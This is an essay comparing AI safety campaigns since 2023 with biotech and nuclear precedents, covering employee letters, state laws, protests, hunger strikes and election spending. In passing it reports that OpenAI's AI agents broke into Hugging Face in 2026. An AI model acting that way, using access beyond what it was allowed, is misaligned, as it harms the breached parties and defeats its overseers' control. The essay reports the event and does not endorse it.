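Everyone observed the halt on some recombinant DNA experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The signers had asked for little, since the halt covered two kinds of experiment, lasted about seven months, and applied to a technique so new that few laboratories could use it. The National Library of Medicine also credits scientists' sense of duty and the power of the NIH, which funded most of the work and could withhold money. That power better explains why scientists followed the 1976 guidelines than why they observed the halt, which began before the NIH had any rules to enforce.

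Berg raised the alarm when little money was at stake. Five years later, he would have had to persuade investors as well as colleagues. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new rules while racing to clone the gene for insulin. Yi sees little evidence in these races that anyone was regulating the technology effectively. The guidelines did not bind private companies at all, because those companies took no federal grants.

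The biologists did get their field to accept limits that slowed its research, which counts against the claimed difference. However, the limits delayed only some experiments, and only briefly. Since those experiments turned out to be fairly safe, nobody knows whether the same people would have accepted a longer halt to prevent a real danger.

### The public and the Cambridge dispute

Some historians have criticised Asilomar for treating the subject as a technical problem for experts. *Trust in Science*, an article about a later proposal to ban some gene editing, quotes Berg's own explanation that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the early 1970s argument over whether anyone should alter human genes faded after the conference, as the debate turned to escaping microbes and who should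 regulate the research. The participants also paid little attention to biological weapons, which was a serious omission. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding a weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering, and a voluntary halt among university scientists could not stop it.

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants at Asilomar that the public had to share in such decisions. A year later, some of its members got the public involvement they wanted in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard University used the classified section of a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about a new laboratory, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. A newspaper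 then ran a cover story about biohazards at Harvard, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years, called hearings. He wanted to know why anyone would do these experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed under stricter conditions than the NIH required. The public had more say in this city than in any other, yet the crippling restrictions Berg feared did not follow. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that local rules helped the companies, because investors knew what to expect and neighbours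 were less likely to stop a project halfway. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but the rules evidently didn't drive them away.

### How much power AI employees have

In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes successes like this to AI researchers' shared culture and bargaining power. They shared a culture because they read the same papers and attended the same conferences. Bargaining power is the ability to make refusal damaging for the other side while bearing one's own losses.

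Much of AI specialists' power over their employers came from scarcity, which made them hard to replace. Estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Companies that sold to the public also had to worry about bad publicity. But few of these workers belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say even after leaving.

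Belfield thought employees could lose bargaining power if the supply of specialists grew faster than demand, or if a larger workforce became less united. He did not discuss AI doing the specialists' work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes the faster progress since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, a threat to resign will worry employers less each year, so employees who want to use their bargaining power have a reason to act soon.

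Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees, including many who will soon be worth tens of millions or even billions of dollars, are looking for good causes to fund. People with that much money can afford to resign and could fund campaigns that companies dislike. But much of their wealth is presumably in shares of the companies they would be criticising.

Employees have not repeated their 2018 Maven success in later disputes over military AI. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon anyway. Even the Maven success had a limited effect on the Pentagon, because other contractors took over the work Google had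 given up. Employees can sometimes stop their own company from doing military work, but it is much harder for them to prevent the work from being done elsewhere.

### Companies that ask to go slower

The employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" tried to deal with that problem by appealing to the government. They published their statement on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counts 1,134 signers at launch, all from companies building frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that there were more than 1,200 by the next day, including senior executives.

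The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter feared that AI research done by AI could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces their request that the US government support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow such research. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers disagree among themselves, which probably explains why the letter is short and cautious.

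Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying that the world may have to slow AI down "at some point in the future", according to thezvi. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the Hugging Face breach was the first security failure he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even with this support from the top, many employees were wary of signing openly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, includes 267 anonymous signers.

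When Berg and his co-signers asked others to stop the experiments that worried them, they stopped their own. The AI employees gave up nothing by signing and asked for the means to slow down later, so their statement is more evidence of concern than of restraint. They had a better excuse for not stopping than the biologists would have had, because a company that stops alone may fall behind.

In 2023 Anthropic made a unilateral pledge to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes commercial sense, but a company needs such a pledge least when it has a comfortable lead.

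In September Amodei proposed a slower pace for the whole industry. His plan has three steps:

- Companies give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, much like an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
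- The United States and its allies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify one.

Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners demanded a pause, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman promised to let in evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." But according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

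Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Beijing has little reason to trust the offer, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

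Anthropic has used its six-week training delay to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and it is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, and the difference roughly indicates how far Anthropic thinks it can restrain itself alone.

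### One community of oil companies and environmentalists

In a 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would do "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace "fossil fuel safety". They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, since two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing the most to advance AI.

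Alexander thought the friendly relations between AI safety advocates and AI companies looked absurd, but he defended them. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that respond to public criticism, and less careful ones would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044, and admitted that the dates were invented. Friendly companies also paid for good safety research and gave researchers access to their latest models. If AI safety advocates turned against the companies, other AI researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, and the field would lose future recruits. He added that the companies might help write regulations, or slow down voluntarily when the danger was close.

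Evaluators have gotten into Anthropic and OpenAI, which is hard to imagine if the companies had regarded the whole AI safety field as an enemy. Amodei makes a related case for building AI in order to make it safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top".

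But he concedes that leading the field also accelerates it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as one towards better safety, which isn't worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. thezvi also says that companies have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators, to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators who need a company's goodwill to do their job can't easily complain about this.

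Closeness to the field may also have limited what the movement asks for. Asilomar shifted the biologists' debate from whether to do the experiments to how to do them. "Pacing" similarly narrows the AI debate to how fast companies should build more capable systems, rather than whether they should. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would decide when that condition applied, and it has just raised $81.3 billion from investors who expect it to continue. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, responded that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

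Alexander's argument works best for measures that a company can adopt without losing its position, such as admitting evaluators. For a long halt, the movement needs people who can oppose the companies without losing their jobs, grants or access. Alexander's fear that pressure on careful companies would benefit careless ones is also less justified if Alberto is right that other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In Cambridge, some of the opponents were insiders. Harvard's own biologists understood the experiments well enough to question them, and the stricter rules came after dissenting scientists took the dispute to the city council.

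### How unusual the overlap is

Physicists warned about a dangerous technology while helping to build it before biologists did. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish research that might help Germany build an atomic bomb, but a French team published anyway. Szilard then helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into building one first. In July 1945 about 70 scientists on the American bomb project signed his petition to President Truman, which opposed using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. The petition didn't reach Truman before the bombing. Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, and Germany had surrendered by then. Yet only one, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience, so people in a race can evidently keep building after their original reason for racing has gone.

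AI safety is not unique in having members who build what they warn about. The overlap is greater than it was in biology, because safety advocates founded leading AI companies and their donors invested in them. Berg's colleagues also expected accidents they could contain, while some AI researchers continue to build something they think might kill everyone. But the difference in funding probably matters more to a campaign. The NIH could cut off funding to biologists who broke its rules, but no public body has comparable leverage over AI companies, because their money comes from investors and customers.

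AI companies and legislators each want the other to help fill that gap. In early September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to slow development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

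## AI safety's own public campaigns since 2023

AI safety advocates' own campaigns are the most direct evidence of what works for their cause. But several coincided with dramatic news about AI, so it is often hard to separate a campaign's effect from that of the news.

### The letter for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Morgan (2026) reports that more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, including Elon Musk. The number of signatories later passed 30,000.

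"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the March 2023 open letter, followed the example of scientists who had restrained their own fields. It said society had already "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, citing human cloning as an example. But when Paul Berg and his co-signers called for a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, they stopped their own. Few of the 2023 signatories had any say over what OpenAI or Google trained next, and Elon Musk, who signed, was setting up his own AI company, which he announced that July.

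No leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, and nothing suggests that it changed his plans. The letter may have had more effect on public debate. By November President Biden had signed an executive order on AI and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The letter deserves only part of the credit, because politicians had other reasons to take an interest, including the millions of people trying ChatGPT.

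The letter's demand soon went out of date, as Leicht says. By 2024 several companies had models at least as good as GPT-4, so a halt at that level no longer made sense. Campaigners moved on to other versions of a pause without the revolt among supporters that Leicht would predict. This is weak evidence against Leicht, however, because people who sign a letter haven't joined anything and have little reason to feel betrayed when its organisers ask for something else.

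### From a vetoed bill to state laws

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model helped cause mass casualties or comparable damage.

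The campaign for the bill was mainly an inside strategy, with some public pressure at the end, when more than 100 Hollywood figures urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. It also relied on the fact, long understood by environmentalists, that companies find it hard to ignore rules set by a state as large as California. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. It passed both houses, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it would give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

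Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it leaves out the shutdown and audit requirements. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amended version in 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

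Safety advocates deserve a good deal of credit for these laws, since they helped put the first bill on the agenda and its defeat led fairly directly to the second bill. California went from the first bill to a signed law in about 20 months, which counts against the claim that campaigns have too little time to produce binding rules. But these laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and neither lets an official halt a dangerous model. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 could agree that the campaign was fast and still think it far too slow to win the laws they want in time.

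The bills also offer some evidence of whether useful demands go out of date. Newsom objected to a rule based on size, yet the law he signed uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators expected the threshold to need revision and told a state agency to recommend updates every year. A law with that provision is easier to change than a slogan. This supports Leicht's view that policy needs to be adjustable, but not his conclusion that a campaign can't ask for adjustable policy.

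### The vote on blocking state laws

In May 2025, while Wiener was working on his second bill, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, making his bill pointless. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

AI safety groups lobbied against the moratorium, but they were a small part of the opposition. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many child safety groups also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium, wanted to protect children online and Tennessee's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. The vote therefore shows that people with quite different worries can defeat the AI industry together. It doesn't show that 99 senators feared losing control of AI, and the safety groups probably can't claim to have decided the result.

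The campaigners also had the easier task, because they only needed the Senate to leave state powers alone. Opponents of GM crops had a similar advantage when European officials failed to approve the crops. But the AI industry has since tried again. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the bill sponsored by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would block many of those laws by statute.

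### Hunger strikes against AI companies

Guido Reichstadter had protested for other causes before he went on hunger strike over AI. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. On 1 September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and called on its managers and employees to stop their work immediately. Morgan reports that he ended the fast after 30 days without a reply from the company.

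Michael Trazzi, who followed his example outside Google DeepMind in London, asked for much less. According to Understanding AI, he and another protester, Denys Sheremet, wanted Google to promise to stop releasing models if every other company did the same. They spent two and a half weeks at the office, though Transformer reports that Trazzi himself fasted for a week. They stopped for health reasons, with no promise from Google. Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when a journalist asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined.

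Trazzi counts this as a success. The question was close to his demand, and the journalist might not have asked it without the publicity from the strike. But Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he might have given the same answer before the strike. He also risked little by giving it, because the condition depends on competitors who had made no such promise.

The next hunger strike was less restrained. Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. His main demand was that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists other demands, including that Anthropic spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty and that every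 product carry a message headed "AI might kill everyone." According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Callender named eight conditions and promised to end the strike if any one was met.

Anthropic could grant a warning label by itself, unlike a treaty, so having several conditions gave the company an easier way to end the protest. But some conditions had nothing to do with Anthropic, such as Callender finding a better use of time in work on "cognition enhancement". A company that can expect a strike to end for unrelated reasons has less reason to give way. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. A second person joined the fast, and several others sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. On 2 December, the strike's tenth day, Pho (2026) remarked in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* on the gap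 between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how few of them will consider drastic measures.

The campaigns' main demand has changed over time. In 2023 campaigners wanted to stop models larger than GPT-4, in 2025 Reichstadter wanted to stop the race to general intelligence, and by late 2026 placards read "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The demand has changed about as often as Leicht said it would need to, and many of the same people have kept protesting. This is some evidence against his claim that supporters won't tolerate a change, but these are committed activists who follow AI closely, and a mass membership might be less flexible.

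### The marches in London and San Francisco

PauseAI's protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. On 28 February 2026 it marched again, with Pull the Plug, whose founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the peak crowd at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including people who came to the discussion afterwards. The two figures could both be right, but only the first measures how many people marched together.

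Pull the Plug's founder came from the climate movement, and so did its main demand. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on a subject, to have the legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Climate campaigners have made the same demand for years with little success. But the group's ties to that movement helped raise turnout at its march, which also drew illustrators worried about their work and people angry about the water that data centres use. Few of the marchers the reporter interviewed had followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the march reached well beyond people who read AI news.

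Three weeks later, on 21 March, Trazzi's group Stop the AI Race marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco. Understanding AI's reporter counted 200 people and called it the largest AI safety protest in American history, compared with about 25 people at earlier ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts attendance at "between a few dozen and a couple hundred", which is consistent with the reporter's count. It describes the crowd as mostly male, nearly all white, and small enough to fit into two train carriages.

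Trazzi told Understanding AI that he wanted to reach Anthropic's employees rather than get the largest possible crowd. Many employees had joined because they thought the company would develop AI responsibly, and he wanted a demand they could support, so he again asked for a pause on condition that everyone else paused too. This demand left out the technical details that people would argue about, but it was also hard to get excited about. Transformer doubts that such hedged demands can ever rally many people.

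That July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking for a way to slow down. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, is a much more obvious cause than a march four months before. By November, David Krueger, a professor who helped to organise the March protest, doubted that demonstrations would have much influence on Anthropic's staff, who were part of the protest's intended audience. He said some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

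In Britain, some campaigners have lobbied politicians more directly. ControlAI claims the support of more than 100 members of parliament for stronger safeguards on advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. That is a better result than either march is known to have achieved, although signing a general call doesn't commit members to vote for a particular bill.

### Why a resignation recruited more people than a breach

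After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 100 people a week signed up to volunteer for PauseAI, which said this was double the earlier rate. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI had 681 sign-ups that week. The figures come from a Guardian article, which Formosa Deportiva reposted and Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* summarises.

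A resignation therefore appears to have brought in far more recruits than the most serious AI accident so far. This fits Social Change Lab's view that a movement needs people with a compelling story. Coxon was a 27-year-old who had given up valuable shares to speak, while the breach had no such person. It also fits Harrison's argument that a trigger event need not be a disaster, since Coxon described what he and his colleagues expected to happen and reported no new harm.

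The two events are hard to separate, though. The earlier breach may have made people more willing to believe Coxon, and one new activist, a bartender called Emma, told the Guardian that both had alarmed her. PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week could also have brought in volunteers. All the figures come from PauseAI, and they don't show how many people were still active a month later.

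A spokesman can also become a liability. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), which carries an AFP interview, reports that Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked. At Stanford University in November, he called the shares blood money but hesitated to part with them, saying he liked money. After several days of online mockery, he promised the proceeds to AI safety organisations.

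Volunteer numbers have grown, but protest crowds are not yet visibly larger. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where IBTimes UK put the crowd at more than 100. That is no larger than the crowd in March, though the March protest was on a Saturday and this one was on a Thursday. PauseAI's London march in November drew "hundreds", about the same as its February march. The volunteers are spread over 17 countries, so they can't all attend one protest, and some may be doing less visible work.

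PauseAI may also have been in a poor position to make use of them. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's funding appeal noted that PauseAI had said it had money only until October, and asked what would happen to its volunteers if the funding gap remained. The trigger event that da Rui and Fournes had wanted to prepare for came a few weeks before that money was due to run out.

Campaigns against data centres attract supporters more reliably. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity best known for defending green belt land, told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, calls the buildings a "very physical, concrete object of protest".

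### Direct action and the attack on Sam Altman's home

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Reichstadter and another member left to found Stop AI, which took its methods from the British climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, according to Techdirt. Stop AI's members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and chained the doors shut. They hoped a trial would let a jury hear about the danger of extinction. In November 2025, an investigator working for their public defender walked on stage during an event to serve Altman with a subpoena.

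That autumn Stop AI elected a new leader, who thought people stopped listening when they were told they were all going to die. Morgan reports that one of the founders, apparently frustrated by the softer message, stormed out of a planning meeting. Soon afterwards OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a senior member of the group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Leicht had warned that supporters would see a change of course as betrayal. This episode is the closest the movement has come to an example, although Stop AI had changed only its message and still wanted a permanent ban.

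On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house before dawn. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence and intimidation. Police also arrested two people for shooting at the house within the next two days, but they reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

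Some critics blamed the movement's language. Fortune (2026) quotes one who said that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young and anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied in the same article that it is easy to confuse violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. By the autumn he was more worried, and told the Guardian that anti-AI violence was likely to become more prominent if demands for accountability went unmet. By then, an attacker had fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician in a dispute over data centres, and vandals had smashed the windows of an AI institute in Montreal.

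Transformer's article on "normies", meaning people outside the AI world, argues that a broader movement would make such attacks less likely. For years AI safety advocates told a small audience that everyone might die, and gave frightened listeners little to do about it. An organised movement gives them meetings to attend, campaigns to join and votes to cast. The article points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably turned people into attackers.

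The climate comparison is reassuring about large movements in general, but the details of the Altman case are less reassuring. The suspect had already found an open organisation that asked people to protest peacefully, and it didn't stop him. The article also reports that people inside AI safety were quick to condemn the attack, while many outsiders celebrated it online. A movement that recruited widely would draw from the same public as those outsiders, so its leaders would have to enforce their rules against violence among people who don't yet share them. Such a movement might still calm more people than it inflamed, but there have been too few attacks to tell.

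There are better arguments for broader membership than this one. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, and women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, though few women work in AI safety. Alex McCoy of Humans First says that Congress will pass something on AI regardless and that organised groups will shape it. Leicht repeats his fear of capture in the same article. The 2025 Senate vote suggests that both are partly right, because the broad coalition won and its reasons had little to do with extinction.

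John Sherman's case shows how hard it is to reach a wider audience without inflaming it. Sherman, a former television producer, joined the Center for AI Safety to lead its public engagement. A little over two weeks later, the center parted ways with him over podcast clips in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down." He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

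Peaceful law-breaking has continued. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance, the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action as far as anyone knows. Police arrested about four people after Stop AI blocked Anthropic's door on the day of the company's share listing. Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, interrupts conferences and dinners. One member's speech from a chair at a London conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Fournes calls this kind of action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray the whole movement as criminals. But his group marched with Pull the Plug, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) lists both groups together, so the public may not distinguish between them.

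### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest public campaign by AI safety advocates was an election campaign modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's. In 2024 that industry's political fund, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars to reward friendly candidates from both parties and punish hostile ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, copied the model in August 2025 with Leading the Future. Supporters of stricter rules responded within months with Public First. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

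| Network | What it wants | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter rules on AI | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites an independent tracker's count of only $79 million in spending across 68 seats in Congress. The gap is probably because the counts include different spending. For instance, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Wiener.

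Leading the Future's success rate looks better than it was because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. When the group took a risk by backing a Republican senator in South Carolina, she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have kept a knowledgeable critic out of Congress without electing a supporter. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

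Public First can cite the elections of Wiener and of Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, as successes. But both are Democrats, and Democrats did well everywhere. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. The results are therefore poor evidence that Public First's spending won seats or that voters chose candidates for their views on AI safety. They do suggest that politicians need not fear the industry's money as much as they did in 2025, and reducing that fear was Public First's purpose. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

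Speed is again an advantage for the campaigners, who founded a fund and helped to elect ten members of Congress in about a year. But a fund needs far fewer allies in the Senate to block a law than to pass one. Anthropic and its chief executive are also among the donors on the safety side. Anthropic forbade spending its own gift on elections, but the donations still make it easy for opponents to call the campaign one company's attempt to regulate its rivals.

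### Whether the warnings drew investment

The best evidence that warnings attract investment is from before 2023. According to Transformer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. That agrees with Landau-Taylor's account of how safety ideas influenced the founders. The evidence is weaker for the later campaigns. Musk signed the pause letter and started an AI company in the same year, but he had co-founded OpenAI long before and hardly needed the letter to convince him that AI was important.

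In its recent share sale, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", and its prospectus admitted that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would not be safe. Investors bought the shares anyway. AFP reports that the first-day closing price valued the company at about $1.27 trillion, while IBTimes UK gives $1.7 trillion. Davis reports that prominent supporters of faster AI development accused Anthropic of being disingenuous about safety. A cynic could also read the warnings as advertising, because they imply that the company's product is powerful.

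Companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, so a warning in a prospectus isn't necessarily a sales pitch. Investors also had Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue to consider. The company's own warnings did not scare investors away from the sale, but showing that the warnings attracted them would require a comparison with a similar company that had kept quiet, and no such company exists. A march of 200 people or a hunger strike is even less likely to have persuaded anyone to invest.

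Public alarm has obstructed some investment in AI, mostly through local votes. On midterm election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. But this local opposition is rarely about losing control of AI.

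## Studies of many movements and experiments on protest

The history of a single campaign can't show what would have happened without it. Researchers try to address this by comparing many movements, by comparing places where rain spoiled a protest with places where it didn't, and by showing people different accounts of a protest and measuring their reactions. The results give protesters some reason for confidence, but the best evidence comes from crowds more than a thousand times larger than any at an AI safety protest.

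### How much protest changed eleven decisions

In the broader of his two 2023 studies, Harrison estimated the counterfactual effect of protests on various limits on technology, which is the probability of each limit with protests minus its probability without them. He counted open letters and other public advocacy as protest.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
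| Stronger British climate policy, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| End of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt on GM crop approvals | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20 to 40 |
| End of SPICE, a British experiment on reflecting sunlight | 10 to 30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5 to 25 |
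| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's change of course | 5 to 15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

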